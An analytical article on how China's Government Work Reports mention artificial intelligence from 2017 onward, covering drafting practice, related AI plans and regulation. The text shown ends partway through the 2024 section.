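# Artificial intelligence in China's Government Work Reports, 2017 to 2025

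## What the Government Work Report is and how its wording is read

Each year, China's premier delivers the Government Work Report to the National People's Congress, the national legislature, on behalf of the State Council, the central government. The premier normally delivers it on March 5, when the legislature's annual session opens. The report reviews the government's past year and sets tasks for the next one. It covers growth, jobs, farming, schools, defence, Hong Kong and diplomacy, so a single technology usually gets only a sentence or two. Artificial intelligence first appeared in the report in 2017, and analysts have since treated each new phrase about it as a clue to policy. How reliable these clues are depends on who writes the report, how carefully they choose individual words, and what officials do after the delegates vote.

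### Drafting, revision and the vote

The State Council is required to deliver the report. Premier Li Keqiang called delivering it a legal obligation at a cabinet meeting in January 2020, according to the State Council (2020). Article 4 in NPC Observer's copy of the *中华人民共和国国务院组织法(修订草案)* (2023), a draft revision of the law that organises the State Council, also requires the State Council to answer to the congress and report its work to it.

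The State Council Research Office, the cabinet's policy staff, drafts the report. Huang Shouhong headed both the office and the drafting group in 2019 (State Council, 2019) and still did in 2024 (Xinhua, *Chief drafter expounds on gov't work report*, 2024). Ning Jizhe, an earlier head of the office, described the routine in a State Council (2015) article. The premier presided over the whole process, and Research Office staff worked through forty to fifty drafts with officials from other departments and local governments and with think-tank specialists. The Party leadership also takes part. Ning said in a second State Council (2015) article that Xi Jinping hosted two meetings of senior Party leaders on that year's draft.

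Official accounts disagree about when the work begins. Ning gave August in one article and September in the other, while Xinhua's *Understanding the 'two sessions'* (2020) puts the start at the end of the year. By January or February, the cabinet has a full draft to discuss, which it then sends to provinces and departments. More than 4,000 copies went out in both 2019 and 2024, and drafters received over 1,200 suggestions in 2019 and over 1,100 in 2024. They also collect advice from the public online. In 2015 they received more than 40,000 suggestions this way, and dozens reached the final text.

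The report's wording can still change after it is delivered. The congress's roughly 3,000 delegates discuss the report in groups for about a week before they vote. Members of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets at the same time, can discuss it and offer views but cannot pass it, as the University of Glasgow's *What Can China’s “Two Sessions” Tell Us about Its Covid-19 "Normalization" Policy?* explains. The drafters revise the report as comments come in. In 2022 Li Keqiang delivered it on March 5, the delegates adopted it on March 11, and the full text came out on March 12 with 92 changes, according to Xinhua's *92 changes made to govt work report during ‘two sessions’ deliberations, discussions* (2022). Most of Xinhua's examples add a clause or so, such as a call for basic research to get a larger share of the country's research spending.

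The cover note on the copy of *政府工作报告* that Li Qiang (2026) read from states that the version the session adopts and Xinhua publishes takes precedence. This matters to anyone who studies the report's exact words, because brokers and journalists quote the delivery-day copy.

### Neighbouring documents, and what a sentence can compel

Much of the report's economic policy is set before the premier delivers it. Each December, the Party leadership sets economic priorities for the coming year at the Central Economic Work Conference. The March report turns those priorities into tasks. Huang said in 2024 that the drafters aimed to implement the decisions of the Party's Central Committee faithfully. A reader looking for what is new in March therefore has to compare the report with the December conference readout as well as the previous year's report.

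The five-year plans cover a longer period. CSIS's *The Drafting Process* lists the Party's leading small group on economics and finance, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, among the bodies that help produce them. The commission also submits its own report at the same session as the premier's. Delegates received the commission's *Report on China's economic, social development plan(2015)* (2015) on March 5 of that year and adopted it on March 15, the same dates as the premier's report. They treat the two as separate items. The 2024 agenda in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *2024年全国“两会”精神专题学习资料汇编* (2024), a study pack for Party groups at the university, lists the work report first and the development plan second.

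Any one sentence in the work report has little legal force. A line about robots or chips, for example, does not bind a company as a statute would. Zang, Ding and Li (2026), in *The Quantitative Evaluation and Optimization Path of China’s Artificial Intelligence Policies*, grade policy documents from five points for laws passed by the congress or its standing committee to one point for local government rules, with State Council regulations and ministry rules in between. The work report does not belong to any of these categories.

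A line about a technology in the report does not release money for it. The delegates vote separately on the budget, which the Ministry of Finance prepares. The premier does announce fiscal totals in the report, such as the deficit of 3 percent of GDP for 2024, but these totals do not show how much a given technology will receive.

Once the congress has approved the report, Huang explained, State Council departments write detailed plans to carry it out. Provinces, cities and counties also come under pressure from above, since they have work reports of their own. Wang (2017), in *Government Work Reports*, did fieldwork in two provinces and found a highly institutionalised national system in which local leaders set their own agendas yet comply with central priorities. Provincial reports can come before the national one. The governors of Anhui and Hubei delivered their 2015 reports in late January,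 weeks before the premier spoke, so any phrase they share with the premier's report may have come from an earlier Party document.

### Signals in the wording

Chinese officials call a fixed official phrase a *tifa* (提法), or set formulation. Once leaders approve one, other officials repeat it word for word, so outsiders pay attention when a phrase appears, changes or drops out.

The drafters give some reason to read the report's wording closely. Xiang Dong, a member of the 2014 drafting group, said in Zhengzhou Evening News' *这份报告是如何出炉的？* (2014) that the group had worked over every sentence and cut nearly everything dispensable. He added that Li Keqiang's rule was to leave out what the government could not do. Ten years later, Huang confirmed that changing the target for new urban jobs from "around" 12 million to "more than" 12 million was deliberate and said it expressed a determination to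 boost employment. Still, these are drafters praising their own care, and Huang's example concerns a headline number that every ministry watches. It is a stretch to assume that drafters deliberate equally over the order of four technologies in a subordinate clause.

Reporters look first for subjects that are new to the report. A first appearance is informative because the report is short, so adding one subject means cutting or shortening another. But it shows only when the subject entered the report, and the policy may be years older. Claims of a first appearance are also easy to get wrong, and only a search of the full Chinese text can settle them.

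Where a phrase appears in the report matters more. The review section lists achievements chosen to impress. Wang argues that the reports help sustain the party-state's legitimacy by celebrating achievements in concrete statistics. When Li Qiang in March 2026 placed AI among the fields in which Chinese research and application were at the world's forefront, he was boasting about 2025 and made no commitment. The premier makes commitments in the task section, though many are too vague to check a year later.

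Analysts also infer a task's priority from its position in the report's list. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, emphasized that building a modern industrial system came first among the ten tasks of 2024. Positions can be compared across years only if the list keeps the same structure, which often changes. Tanaka (2015), in *2015 年政府活動報告のポイント*, a Japanese briefing, compares the task headings of 2014 and 2015. In 2014 innovation had its own heading, the sixth of ten. In 2015 the drafters merged the ten headings into five, and innovation became the last sub-item under the second. Judged by position alone, innovation would seem to have been demoted, but Tanaka attributes the change to the drafters simplifying the report, as they had in 2013.

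The verbs roughly indicate how committed the government is. A 2015 State Council guideline told officials to "explore" (探索) cloud platforms for internet finance but to "vigorously develop" (大力发展) smart manufacturing, and "explore" is the more tentative of the two. But strong verbs are easy to write, and officials use them freely. English translations also vary too much for readers to track a change of verb from year to year. Three translators rendered 积极推进, a phrase in the same guideline's title, as "vigorously moving forward", "vigorously advancing" and "actively promoting".

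A named initiative or "action plan" matters more than a passing mention because ministries can issue documents under the name and outsiders can look for them. But naming an initiative does not set a deadline for those documents. The premier first named AI Plus, the initiative to spread AI through the economy, in March 2024, and the State Council did not issue its opinions on carrying it out until August 2025.

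Raw word counts are the most popular kind of evidence and the weakest. CGTN used one as a headline, *'Reform' mentioned 97 times in government work report*. Geopolitechs counted 26 uses of "science and technology" in 2024 and called it a ten-year high. The Heritage Foundation's *China’s Legislative Session Focuses on Stability, Bolsters Xi’s Position* went further and summed up the rationale for a whole year's policy as maintaining stability, a concept Li Keqiang had referred to 55 times. But "stable" can describe many different things. In the outline of the 2020 report that the State Council (2020) published, one heading concerns stable businesses and employment and another stable foreign trade. A word count treats these as one theme. It also rises and falls with the length of the text, which the drafters change from year to year.

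Omissions are even harder to interpret. The report customarily includes a growth target, but in 2020, as the pandemic spread, Li Keqiang gave none. Sun Guojun, of the drafting group, attributed this to uncertainty about the virus and the world economy, and said growth had not become less important, in remarks that the Zhengzhou government republished. Jobs, livelihoods and poverty relief took priority that year. Since a crisis can lead to the omission of even the report's best-known number, the absence of a phrase about a technology is weak evidence that leaders have lost interest in it.

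### Internet Plus, March to July 2015

Internet Plus (互联网+), the policy of applying the internet across traditional industries, is a case where these signals can be compared with what the government then did. Li Keqiang announced it on March 5, 2015, in the task section. The English copy that China Daily (2015) carried that day has one sentence on it, in a paragraph about emerging industries. The government would draw up an action plan under that name to bring cloud computing, big data, the mobile internet and the Internet of Things into manufacturing. AI is not among these technologies. The government would also encourage e-commerce, industrial networks and internet banking, and help internet companies expand abroad. The next sentence of the report mentions a 40 billion yuan state fund for emerging industries, but that fund already existed and Li did not assign any of it to Internet Plus.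 The delegates adopted the report on March 15, according to the official English text, *Report on the Work of the Government* (Li Keqiang, 2015).

The next day's coverage looked at whether the wording was new and how often the topic came up. Li Haixia (2015), in *"互联网+"首现政府工作报告将对我国产生深远影响*, an article for People's Daily Online, stressed that the phrase "Internet Plus" was new to the report and that internet development came up in three places, one more than the year before. That increase is too small to mean much. The verb was better evidence, because Li Keqiang had undertaken to "formulate" (制定) a plan, and readers could later check whether one had appeared.

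The State Council's *国务院关于积极推进“互联网+”行动的指导意见* (2015) appeared within four months. It is dated July 1, and the State Council put it on its website on July 4, according to USITO's *State Council Provides Guidance on the "Internet Plus" Action Plan*. It sets goals for 2018 and 2025 and lists eleven areas of action, the last of which is artificial intelligence. It also covers medicine, education, logistics and finance, the four fields Li Haixia had expected to benefit.

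The AI passage is far more concrete than the premier's sentence. The State Council called for computing clusters that could support very large-scale deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) and for huge libraries of speech, image, video and map data to train on. It wanted computer vision, speech processing, biometric recognition and language understanding in commercial use, and it singled out smart homes, cars, security equipment, wearable devices and robots as products. It also wanted a few companies to lead AI development worldwide. Four agencies were responsible for this work, with the National Development and Reform Commission in the lead.

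Zang and colleagues write that the guideline made AI a core field of development, but this overstates its importance, since AI was the last of eleven items. In the funding clauses, the State Council promised more central budget investment in major Internet Plus projects but gave no sum. It listed four technologies as typical of those projects, the same four Li Keqiang had named in March, none of them AI.

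AI got its own plan in 2016. According to the opening of CSET's translation, *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (2016), officials wrote the plan to implement the 2015 guideline. They set out nine groups of projects, from core research to home robots, and aimed for an AI market on the scale of a hundred billion yuan by 2018. They listed the central budget, industrial upgrading funds and national research programmes as funding sources, again without amounts. One sentence in the task section had thus led to a guideline and then to a national AI plan before a premier first used the words "artificial intelligence" in a work report. A search of the reports for 人工智能 alone would miss this sequence.

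## The reports of 2017 to 2019: from first mention to "Intelligent Plus"

Li Keqiang delivered all three reports. Each has a single clause on AI, listed among the industrial tasks, and in 2019 Li also introduced the phrase "Intelligent Plus" (智能+). The main AI policy of the period, the New Generation AI Development Plan, came out in July 2017, between the first report and the second.

### 2017: one technology in a list

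*2017年政府工作报告* (Li, 2017) uses the term 人工智能 once, in a paragraph on emerging industries under the fourth of its tasks, upgrading the real economy through innovation. Li promised to 加快新材料、新能源、人工智能……等技术研发和转化, or, in the official English, to "accelerate R&D on and commercialization of" six named technologies, among others. AI came third, after new materials and new energy and ahead of chips, biopharmaceuticals and 5G. It was new to the report, but Li attached no deadline, budget or action plan to it. The same sentence opens with a promise to carry out the government's existing plan for strategic emerging industries.

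Press quotations from the day Li delivered the report lack "new energy". In SCMP's *Artificial intelligence given priority development status*, Li goes straight from new materials to AI, as he does in the Chinese text that Science and Technology Daily (2017) printed on March 6. The newspaper abridged the report, but it is unlikely to have cut the words for space, because the English quotation omits them too. The drafters almost certainly added "new energy" before the delegates adopted the report on March 15, the date given in Xinhua's English version, *Full Text* (Li, 2017). They also seem to have added to the paragraph a clause on guiding the "healthy development" of emerging industries and a call for information networks to be safer as well as faster and cheaper. Huanqiu's *政府工作报告修改78处包含楼市内容 楼市怎么走?* (2017) counted 78 changes to that year's report, but its examples concern housing.

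The insertion moved AI from second to third in the list, but this is not evidence that AI became a lower priority for the leadership within ten days. Changes in the order of such lists from one year to the next are no better evidence of changing priorities.

In the same paragraph, Li said the government would write rules for emerging industries on the principle of 鼓励创新、包容审慎, which the official English renders as encouraging innovation and regulating "in a tolerant and prudent way". This means letting new kinds of business grow while officials work out which rules they need. The sentence before this promise is about the sharing economy, so the drafters were probably thinking of ride-hailing and shared bicycles more than of machine learning, even though the paragraph also mentions AI.

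The thinking behind tolerant and prudent regulation also predated March 2017. In its fourth document of that year, an opinion on new growth drivers, the State Council's General Office had already said that the rules in some parts of the economy no longer suited new trends, and had called for institutions that would tolerate and support new ventures. In 2018 Li listed tolerant and prudent regulation among the government's achievements of the previous five years, next to Internet Plus. In 2019 he said the government would keep to it (坚持包容审慎监管), then mentioned platform companies and the sharing economy. He never applied it to AI by name in these reports.

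Commentators disagreed about how much the first mention mattered. The *South China Morning Post* (SCMP) reported that China had pledged to prioritise AI for the first time. Hu, in *How China is Becoming a World Leader in Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the report had singled AI out and inferred that Beijing was determined to support the industry. However, the report named AI in a list of five or six technologies, which does not seem to single it out. Meng (2017), in *The future is here*, also in the SCMP, was more cautious and thought the mention showed that AI had caught the attention of top decision-makers but was too brief to make China a world leader. During the same session, the founders of Baidu, Xiaomi and Geely asked the government to go further by bringing companies together for AI research and helping to turn the results into products.

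Meng had the better reading of the sentence, though Hu and SCMP were right about where policy was heading. The evidence that AI was a priority came from the National Development and Reform Commission, which, according to SCMP, had already approved 19 national engineering laboratories that year, three of them for AI research and application. Hu adds that the commission had appointed Baidu to lead the deep learning laboratory just before the session opened. Li's sentence, by contrast, did not create any institutions or name a company to run one. Larry Cao of the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, told SCMP that strong government funding would give China an edge in AI, but Li had not offered any.

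SCMP also reported a forecast by CCID Consulting that China's AI market would grow from 24 billion yuan in 2016 to 38 billion by 2018. The forecast came from a research report that CCID had recently produced, so it is not evidence of the effect of Li's speech. In the Internet Plus AI plan of 2016, officials had set a goal for 2018 of a market on the scale of a hundred billion yuan, well over twice CCID's forecast. CCID and the officials may have defined AI differently, but the gap is still a reason to distrust any market figure quoted as proof that a phrase in the Government Work Report had worked.

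### The New Generation AI Development Plan

The State Council completed the plan on July 8, 2017, and released it on July 20, according to the translation by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *Full Translation*. It set goals for three dates:

| Year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
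| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, with some technologies leading the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws, and the capacity to assess and control security risks |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, with China the world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws and ethical norms |

The State Council's goal for 2030 is world leadership, which Meng thought the March sentence could not bring about. It ranked China second in the world for AI papers and patents, but acknowledged that the country had too little major original work in basic theory and core algorithms, was weak in high-end chips, and did not have nearly enough leading AI researchers.

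The plan also covers far more than the work reports. The State Council wanted AI in medicine, the courts, environmental protection and national defence, and it expected AI to help the authorities forecast threats to social stability. It warned that the technology could disrupt employment, violate privacy and strain international relations. Li's three clauses don't mention risk and present AI purely as a matter of industrial growth.

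The March report was at most a weak hint of the plan. Li had announced the Internet Plus plan in advance, but he did not promise an AI plan in 2017, and nobody could have predicted one from the sentence that mentioned AI.

More likely, the sentence and the plan both came out of work already under way. The State Council cited the 2016 Internet Plus AI plan and existing national research projects as foundations for the new plan. In the review section of the March report, Li also said the government had launched major science and technology programmes running to 2030, the year the AI plan ends. This evidence does not establish when the drafting began. Four months may have been enough to write a plan with figures for three dates and tasks ranging from theory to defence, since the Internet Plus guideline had taken no longer.

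### 2018: a clause of its own

On March 5, 2018, Li promised to 加强新一代人工智能研发应用 (strengthen the research, development and application of new-generation AI). AI, which had been one item in a list in 2017, now had its own verb in a thirteen-character clause. In China Daily's full text, *2018年政府工作报告(双语全文)* (2018), the clause comes between a big data programme and a promise to extend Internet Plus in medicine, elderly care, education, culture and sport. Three other technologies from the 2017 list, integrated circuits, 5G and new materials, moved to a passage on manufacturing.

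The important addition is "new-generation" (新一代), which repeats wording from the title of the July plan, 新一代人工智能发展规划. By March 2018 it was a set phrase, and officials would have recognised the reference. English readers can miss the link more easily because translators use both "new generation" and "next generation". Creemers and colleagues first translated the plan's title with "next", and their editor later changed it to "new".

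Some later broker research dates AI's first appearance in the report to 2018, but the term 人工智能 appears in both the delivery-day and final versions of the 2017 text. The mistake may come from treating the first separate clause on AI as the first mention.

In 2018, AI also moved from the fourth task to the first, which covered supply-side structural reform, the government's campaign to cut excess capacity, debt and business costs. The change was not specific to AI, because the drafters moved Internet Plus along with it. The task list itself also changed. *2018 年政府活動報告のポイント* (Tanaka, 2018) compares the two years' lists and shows that innovation went from fourth in 2017 to second in 2018, under a new heading about building an innovative country. In 2019 the AI clause was back under innovation, by then the third task. Position in the list is therefore a poor measure of priority, since it would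 imply that the government promoted AI and then demoted it while the same national plan stayed in force.

Officials had in any case gone well beyond the clause before Li delivered it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a three-year AI action plan for 2018 to 2020, dated December 12, 2017, which Triolo and Kania (2018), in *Translation*, put into English. The ministry wrote it to carry out both the July plan and Made in China 2025, the programme for upgrading Chinese manufacturing. It named eight groups of products, including connected vehicles, service robots, drones and translation systems, and set targets for most of them. By 2020, for example:

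- face recognition in complex, moving scenes was to identify people correctly more than 90 percent of the time
- speech recognition in Chinese was to average 96 percent accuracy
- medical imaging systems were to miss fewer than 1 percent of cases of common diseases

These are targets that an outsider could check. "Strengthen" is not.

A second follow-up document, CSET's *Work Plan Unveiling the Key Tasks for Innovation in the New Generation* (2018), covers sixteen areas of application and includes the forms that companies needed to apply for government support. Like the ministry's document, it cites the July plan as its authority. These two documents were the relevant ones for companies seeking help with a robot or a chip.

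*Proposals from deputies, advisers help steer goals* (Zhang, 2018) reports that the drafters made 86 changes to the 2018 report after Li delivered it. They added phrases about building "smart societies" and promoting smart manufacturing, but the AI clause was already in the text Li read out. Han Wenxiu, a deputy director of the State Council Research Office, explained why the drafters had rejected other suggestions. Some concerned national strategies that the leadership had not yet settled, and some asked for support for a particular industry or region, which needed an overall arrangement. Li asked the office to keep these ideas on record for later policies. If the drafters generally leave support for single industries to other documents, one would expect a short clause on AI even in a year when AI mattered a great deal.

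### 2019: Intelligent Plus

Li (2019), in *2019年政府工作报告(双语全文)*, divided the subject between two paragraphs. In the first, on traditional industries, he promised to build industrial internet platforms, which connect factory machines and pool their data, and to expand Intelligent Plus to help manufacturers upgrade (打造工业互联网平台，拓展“智能+”，为制造业转型升级赋能). In the second, on emerging industries, he promised to deepen the research, development and application of big data, AI and the like (深化大数据、人工智能等研发应用).

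The AI clause no longer included "new-generation", and AI again shared its verb with another technology. Although the wording is a step back from 2018, the change is better read as a matter of drafting, because the July plan was still in force and the ministry was still working towards its targets for 2020. "Deepen" also implies, correctly, that the work had already begun.

Li did not define Intelligent Plus. He spoke of expanding it, though the phrase was new to the report. The policy behind it was familiar. In 2017 he had called smart manufacturing the main direction for upgrading traditional industries, and had wanted them to use big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things. The ministry's action plan of December 2017 had a part on using AI in factories. Li had also named Made in China 2025 in the reports of 2017 and 2018, but he left it out in 2019, by which time the programme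 had become a grievance in the trade dispute with the United States. Intelligent Plus may have been a convenient way to talk about the same factories under a name that had not yet drawn complaints, though this is a guess from the timing.

The name also suggests that Intelligent Plus was an upgrade of Internet Plus, which is partly accurate as a description of the technology. In the July plan, the State Council described the economy as moving from digitisation and networking to "intelligentization". On that view, companies first connect their machines and then use AI on the data.

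Intelligent Plus did not displace Internet Plus as policy. In the same 2019 report, Li called for faster work on Internet Plus "in all industries and sectors", in the wording of China Daily's *Major tasks for 2019* (2019), but tied Intelligent Plus only to manufacturing. Internet Plus already covered manufacturing too. A policy compilation by the Shanghai Stock Exchange lists a State Council guideline of November 2017 on developing the industrial internet through "Internet Plus advanced manufacturing", so the platforms in Li's Intelligent Plus sentence were already part of Internet Plus policy.

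According to *Government Work Report amended to reflect future goals* (Xu, 2019), the delegates adopted the report on March 15, after the drafters had made 83 changes. Four days later, the Central Comprehensively Deepening Reforms Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs, approved guiding opinions on integrating AI with the real economy. These opinions are the closest thing to a follow-up, but they came from the Party, and so soon after the vote that officials must have drafted them beforehand. Their title also does not use the phrase "Intelligent Plus".

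The State Council does not appear to have issued any action plan or guideline under the name Intelligent Plus. Li had promised a plan for Internet Plus, but he promised only to "expand" Intelligent Plus, so ministries had no document to produce.

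## The reports of 2020 to 2023: AI within the digital economy

Li Keqiang delivered four more reports before he left office in March 2023. The term 人工智能 does not occur in the full Chinese texts of 2020 and 2021. It occurs once in 2022, among the year's tasks, and once in 2023, in a list of past achievements. Over the same four years, officials listed AI first among the research fields in a five-year plan and wrote some of the world's first rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI. The period is therefore a good test of the common inference that leaders care less about a subject once it drops out of the report.

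### 2020: new infrastructure

The session opened on May 22, more than two months late because of the pandemic. Xinhua noted that day that the economy had shrunk by 6.8 percent in the first quarter, and many of Li's promises concerned jobs, tax relief and loans for small firms.

On industry, Li promised to "promote the industrial internet, boost smart manufacturing, and foster clusters of emerging industries" (发展工业互联网，推进智能制造，培育新兴产业集群), in the official English given in 新华网's *2020年政府工作报告(双语全文)* (2020). He also promised to advance Internet Plus across the board, but he dropped Intelligent Plus, which he had introduced a year before. The paragraph on science covers national laboratories, basic research and open contests to lead key projects. It names no specific technologies, so AI was not the only one left out. In the part on social programmes, Li promised Internet Plus healthcare and more information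 technology in schools, but he did not mention AI there either.

Companies were nevertheless using AI against the virus. Xinhua's article on the report quotes Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, which had rushed to develop a telephone robot for medical work.

In the part of the speech on investment, Li promised "new infrastructure" (新型基础设施), giving as examples information networks, 5G applications, data centres and charging stations for electric cars. The official definition, which the National Development and Reform Commission had given on April 20, a month before the speech, was wider. It divided new infrastructure into three kinds. AI came under the first, information infrastructure, alongside cloud computing and blockchain. It also came under the second, which covers transport, energy and other older networks upgraded with digital technology. The third is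 research facilities. AI was therefore part of the programme Li announced, although he did not say so.

At the Central Economic Work Conference of December 2018, the Party listed AI first among its examples of new infrastructure. In March 2020 the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body, mentioned 5G networks and data centres instead. Li's drafters probably took their examples from the Standing Committee.

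Li announced 3.75 trillion yuan of special local government bonds, 1.6 trillion more than in 2019, and 600 billion yuan of investment from the central budget. He gave priority to new infrastructure, urbanisation, and major transport and water projects, but did not divide the money among them or set aside a share for AI.

### 2021: "Digital China" and the five-year plan

In 2021 Li promised to speed up digitalisation, create new strengths in the digital economy (打造数字经济新优势) and build a "Digital China" (建设数字中国). The passage covers digital industries, the digital upgrading of older ones, digital society and digital government, but does not name any technologies.

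Li told the delegates that he was only summarising the 14th Five-Year Plan, the national development plan for 2021 to 2025. They had the full draft in front of them. The agenda in 上海交通大学党委宣传部's *2021年全国“两会”精神专题学习资料* (2021), a university study pack, lists the plan as a separate item after the work report. The delegates approved the plan on March 11.

AI is prominent in the plan, though its rank varies between lists. It comes first among eight frontier fields for major national research projects, ahead of quantum information and integrated circuits. A box on research priorities also starts with "new-generation AI", where the goals are advances in basic theory, specialised chips and open-source platforms such as deep learning frameworks. In the chapter on the digital economy, AI comes first in a sentence on emerging digital industries but sixth of seven in the accompanying box, after blockchain.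 The planners seem to have treated AI both as a leading research field and as one of several digital industries.

Some coverage did not distinguish between the two documents. The summary at the top of the South China Morning Post's *China’s ‘two sessions’ 2021* (2021) attributes the aim of nurturing AI, blockchain and cloud computing to the work report and the plan together. All three are in the plan, but AI is not in the report.

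Li committed the government to AI indirectly, by promising to press ahead with the "Science and Technology Innovation 2030" major projects, one of which is devoted to new-generation AI. He also used 智能化, usually translated as "intelligentisation" or "smart technology", for farming and for the armed forces. And he warned, for the first time in these reports, that smart services must suit elderly and disabled people and that smart tools must not become an obstacle in their daily lives. A search for 人工智能 misses all of these passages.

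### 2022: AI as a digital industry

AI reappeared in a new paragraph on the digital economy, the last under the fourth task, innovation. Li promised to foster and expand digital industries such as integrated circuits and AI (培育壮大集成电路、人工智能等数字产业). The verb and the category match the five-year plan's sentence on emerging digital industries, but that sentence does not mention integrated circuits. The drafters therefore seem to have borrowed its wording and added integrated circuits at the start of the list.

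Chinese planners distinguish the growth of industries that make digital technology (数字产业化) from the use of that technology in other industries (产业数字化). Li placed AI in the first group by calling it a digital industry, whereas Intelligent Plus had belonged to the second. The rest of the 2022 sentence also concerns production, since Li wanted China to become better at developing and supplying key software and hardware. His pairing of AI with integrated circuits looked well chosen seven months later, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

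The State Council's digital economy plan for 2021 to 2025 aimed to raise the core digital industries' share of GDP from 7.8 percent in 2020 to 10 percent by 2025. These industries include telecoms, electronics and software, so the goal could be met without any growth in AI.

In the same paragraph, Li promised an integrated national system of data centres, which was already under way. In February 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission and other agencies had finished approving a network of computing hubs, many of them in western provinces with cheaper power. Rules on recommendation algorithms had also come into force on March 1, four days before the speech. They require companies to let users turn off personalised recommendations and to register algorithms that could sway public opinion. Li did not mention algorithms and spoke only of completing the rules for areas including "emerging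 fields" (新兴领域).

### 2023: Li's last report and the arrival of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and by February 2023 Chinese technology companies were racing to announce rivals. Li delivered his last report on March 5. He mentioned AI once, in the review section, among ten fields in which new results had kept emerging over the previous five years. It came ninth, between large aircraft and biomedicine.

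Most of the list in Li's report repeats one that Xi Jinping gave at the Party congress in October 2022. Nine of Xi's ten fields of achievement reappear in the same order, but the drafters removed new energy technology and added AI. A shorter list of the same kind that Li gave in 2021 included supercomputing and quantum information but not AI. The addition suggests that somebody wanted AI on the list, though whether ChatGPT influenced the decision is a guess.

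The task section does not mention AI. The closest clause is a promise to speed up the development and wider use of frontier technologies (加快前沿技术研发和应用推广). Three months earlier, the Central Economic Work Conference had used the same words but named the technologies as new energy, AI, biomanufacturing, low-carbon technology and quantum computing, a list the drafters left out. Li said in the speech that he would outline only a few priorities because a new government was about to take over.

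Other officials spoke more freely. On the day Li spoke, reporters at the congress asked the science minister, Wang Zhigang, about ChatGPT. He compared the field to football, in which everyone dribbles and shoots but few do it as well as Lionel Messi, and acknowledged that China had work to do.

The Politburo took up the subject at its quarterly meeting on the economy on April 28, less than eight weeks after the speech. The readout has one sentence on AI: 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险 (take the development of general AI seriously, create an environment for innovation and guard against risks). 通用人工智能 is the usual Chinese for "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can match people across most tasks, but it can also mean general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The Beijing city government read the term broadly in May, when it issued measures to promote "general AI" that dealt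 largely with computing power, training data and large language models.

Li had mentioned AI in March to boast about past research. The Politburo gave an instruction, and it mentioned risk, which none of Li's clauses on AI had done.

On April 11, 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules to address the risks of generative AI, systems that produce text, images and other content. Seven agencies issued the final version in July, and it took effect on August 15. The rules apply to services offered to the public in China, but not to research or internal use. Providers are responsible for the content their systems generate, which must uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment, and their providers must register the algorithms.

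The final rules were milder than the draft. The April draft required all generated content to be true and accurate, while the July rules required only that providers take effective measures to improve accuracy. The draft already supported Chinese work on algorithms, and the final rules added support for chips and software platforms. They also promised "tolerant and prudent" (包容审慎) supervision of generative AI, explicitly applying to it a phrase Li had used for the sharing economy. The milder rules fit the Politburo's call for innovation, but companies had also lobbied against the draft, and the two influences cannot be separated by timing alone.

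### Does silence mean lower priority?

Li had named AI three years running, but in 2020 he left it out while keeping 5G, data centres and the industrial internet. Lack of space cannot fully explain the omission, because the report still mentioned parking spaces and pedestrian streets. In 2021 he also promised to curb monopolies and the "disorderly expansion of capital", during a campaign against the internet companies that did much of China's AI research. A reader in March 2021 could reasonably have suspected that the leadership was becoming less enthusiastic about AI.

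But the omissions of AI in these years are weak evidence that the drafters did not care about it, because drafters who did care could easily have left it out. The 2020 report had about 10,500 characters, against 19,000 to 20,000 in each of the previous three years, according to an article that the Zhengzhou government republished. If the drafters had cut at random, a single clause on AI would have had an almost even chance of being lost. In fact they chose what to keep, and they had more reason to keep parking spaces, which would help car sales that summer, than AI research. The 2021 report was much longer, but the delegates also had the five-year plan in front of them, so the drafters could leave AI to the plan. In 2023 the drafters shortened a sentence from the previous December, cutting its mention of AI.

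The plans are the best evidence that the leadership had not lost interest in AI in 2021. The 14th Five-Year Plan, which the same delegates approved in the same week as that year's work report, put AI first among its research priorities. The New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 also remained in force throughout the period, with its goals for 2025 and 2030 unchanged.

Evidence on spending supports the same conclusion, but there is much less of it. The science ministry continued to fund the AI project within the 2030 programmes. In early 2020, at the height of the pandemic in China, it also approved new AI pilot zones in four cities, including Chongqing. Chongqing's mayor said in January 2023 that work on the zone was advancing solidly, but this is weak evidence because mayors rarely report poor progress. The central budget has no line for AI, so nobody can tell whether total government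 spending on it fell in the years when Li did not mention it.

Regulation is more ambiguous evidence of support, because governments also write rules for things they want less of. The algorithm rules of 2022 and the synthetic media rules that took effect in January 2023, which require labels on some AI-generated content, show that officials were paying attention to AI, but not that they favoured it. The generative AI rules are better evidence, because in them the agencies also promised to encourage the technology.

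If the reports omitted AI for two years because it had become a lower priority, its return in 2022 should have marked a rise in priority. Consistent with this, six agencies issued guidance that summer on finding practical uses for AI, and the science ministry chose ten areas for demonstration projects, including farms, ports and mines. But the agencies wrote the guidance to carry out the 2017 plan, which had also been in force during the two years when the reports omitted AI.

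## The reports of 2024 and 2025: the "AI Plus" initiative

Li Qiang succeeded Li Keqiang as premier in March 2023 and delivered his first Government Work Report a year later. The term 人工智能 occurs three times in the full Chinese text of that report and three times in the 2025 report. Li Keqiang had never mentioned AI in more than one clause of a report.

### 2024: a name without a definition

In the review section, Li Qiang said new results had kept emerging in frontier fields such as AI and quantum technology, which is close to what Li Keqiang had said in 2023. The other two mentions of AI are side by side in the task section. Li Qiang first promised to deepen the research, development and application of big data, AI and the like (深化大数据、人工智能等研发应用), in a clause identical to the one in the 2019 report. He then promised to "launch an AI Plus initiative" (开展“人工智能+”行动), which is the only new AI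 item in the 2024 tasks.

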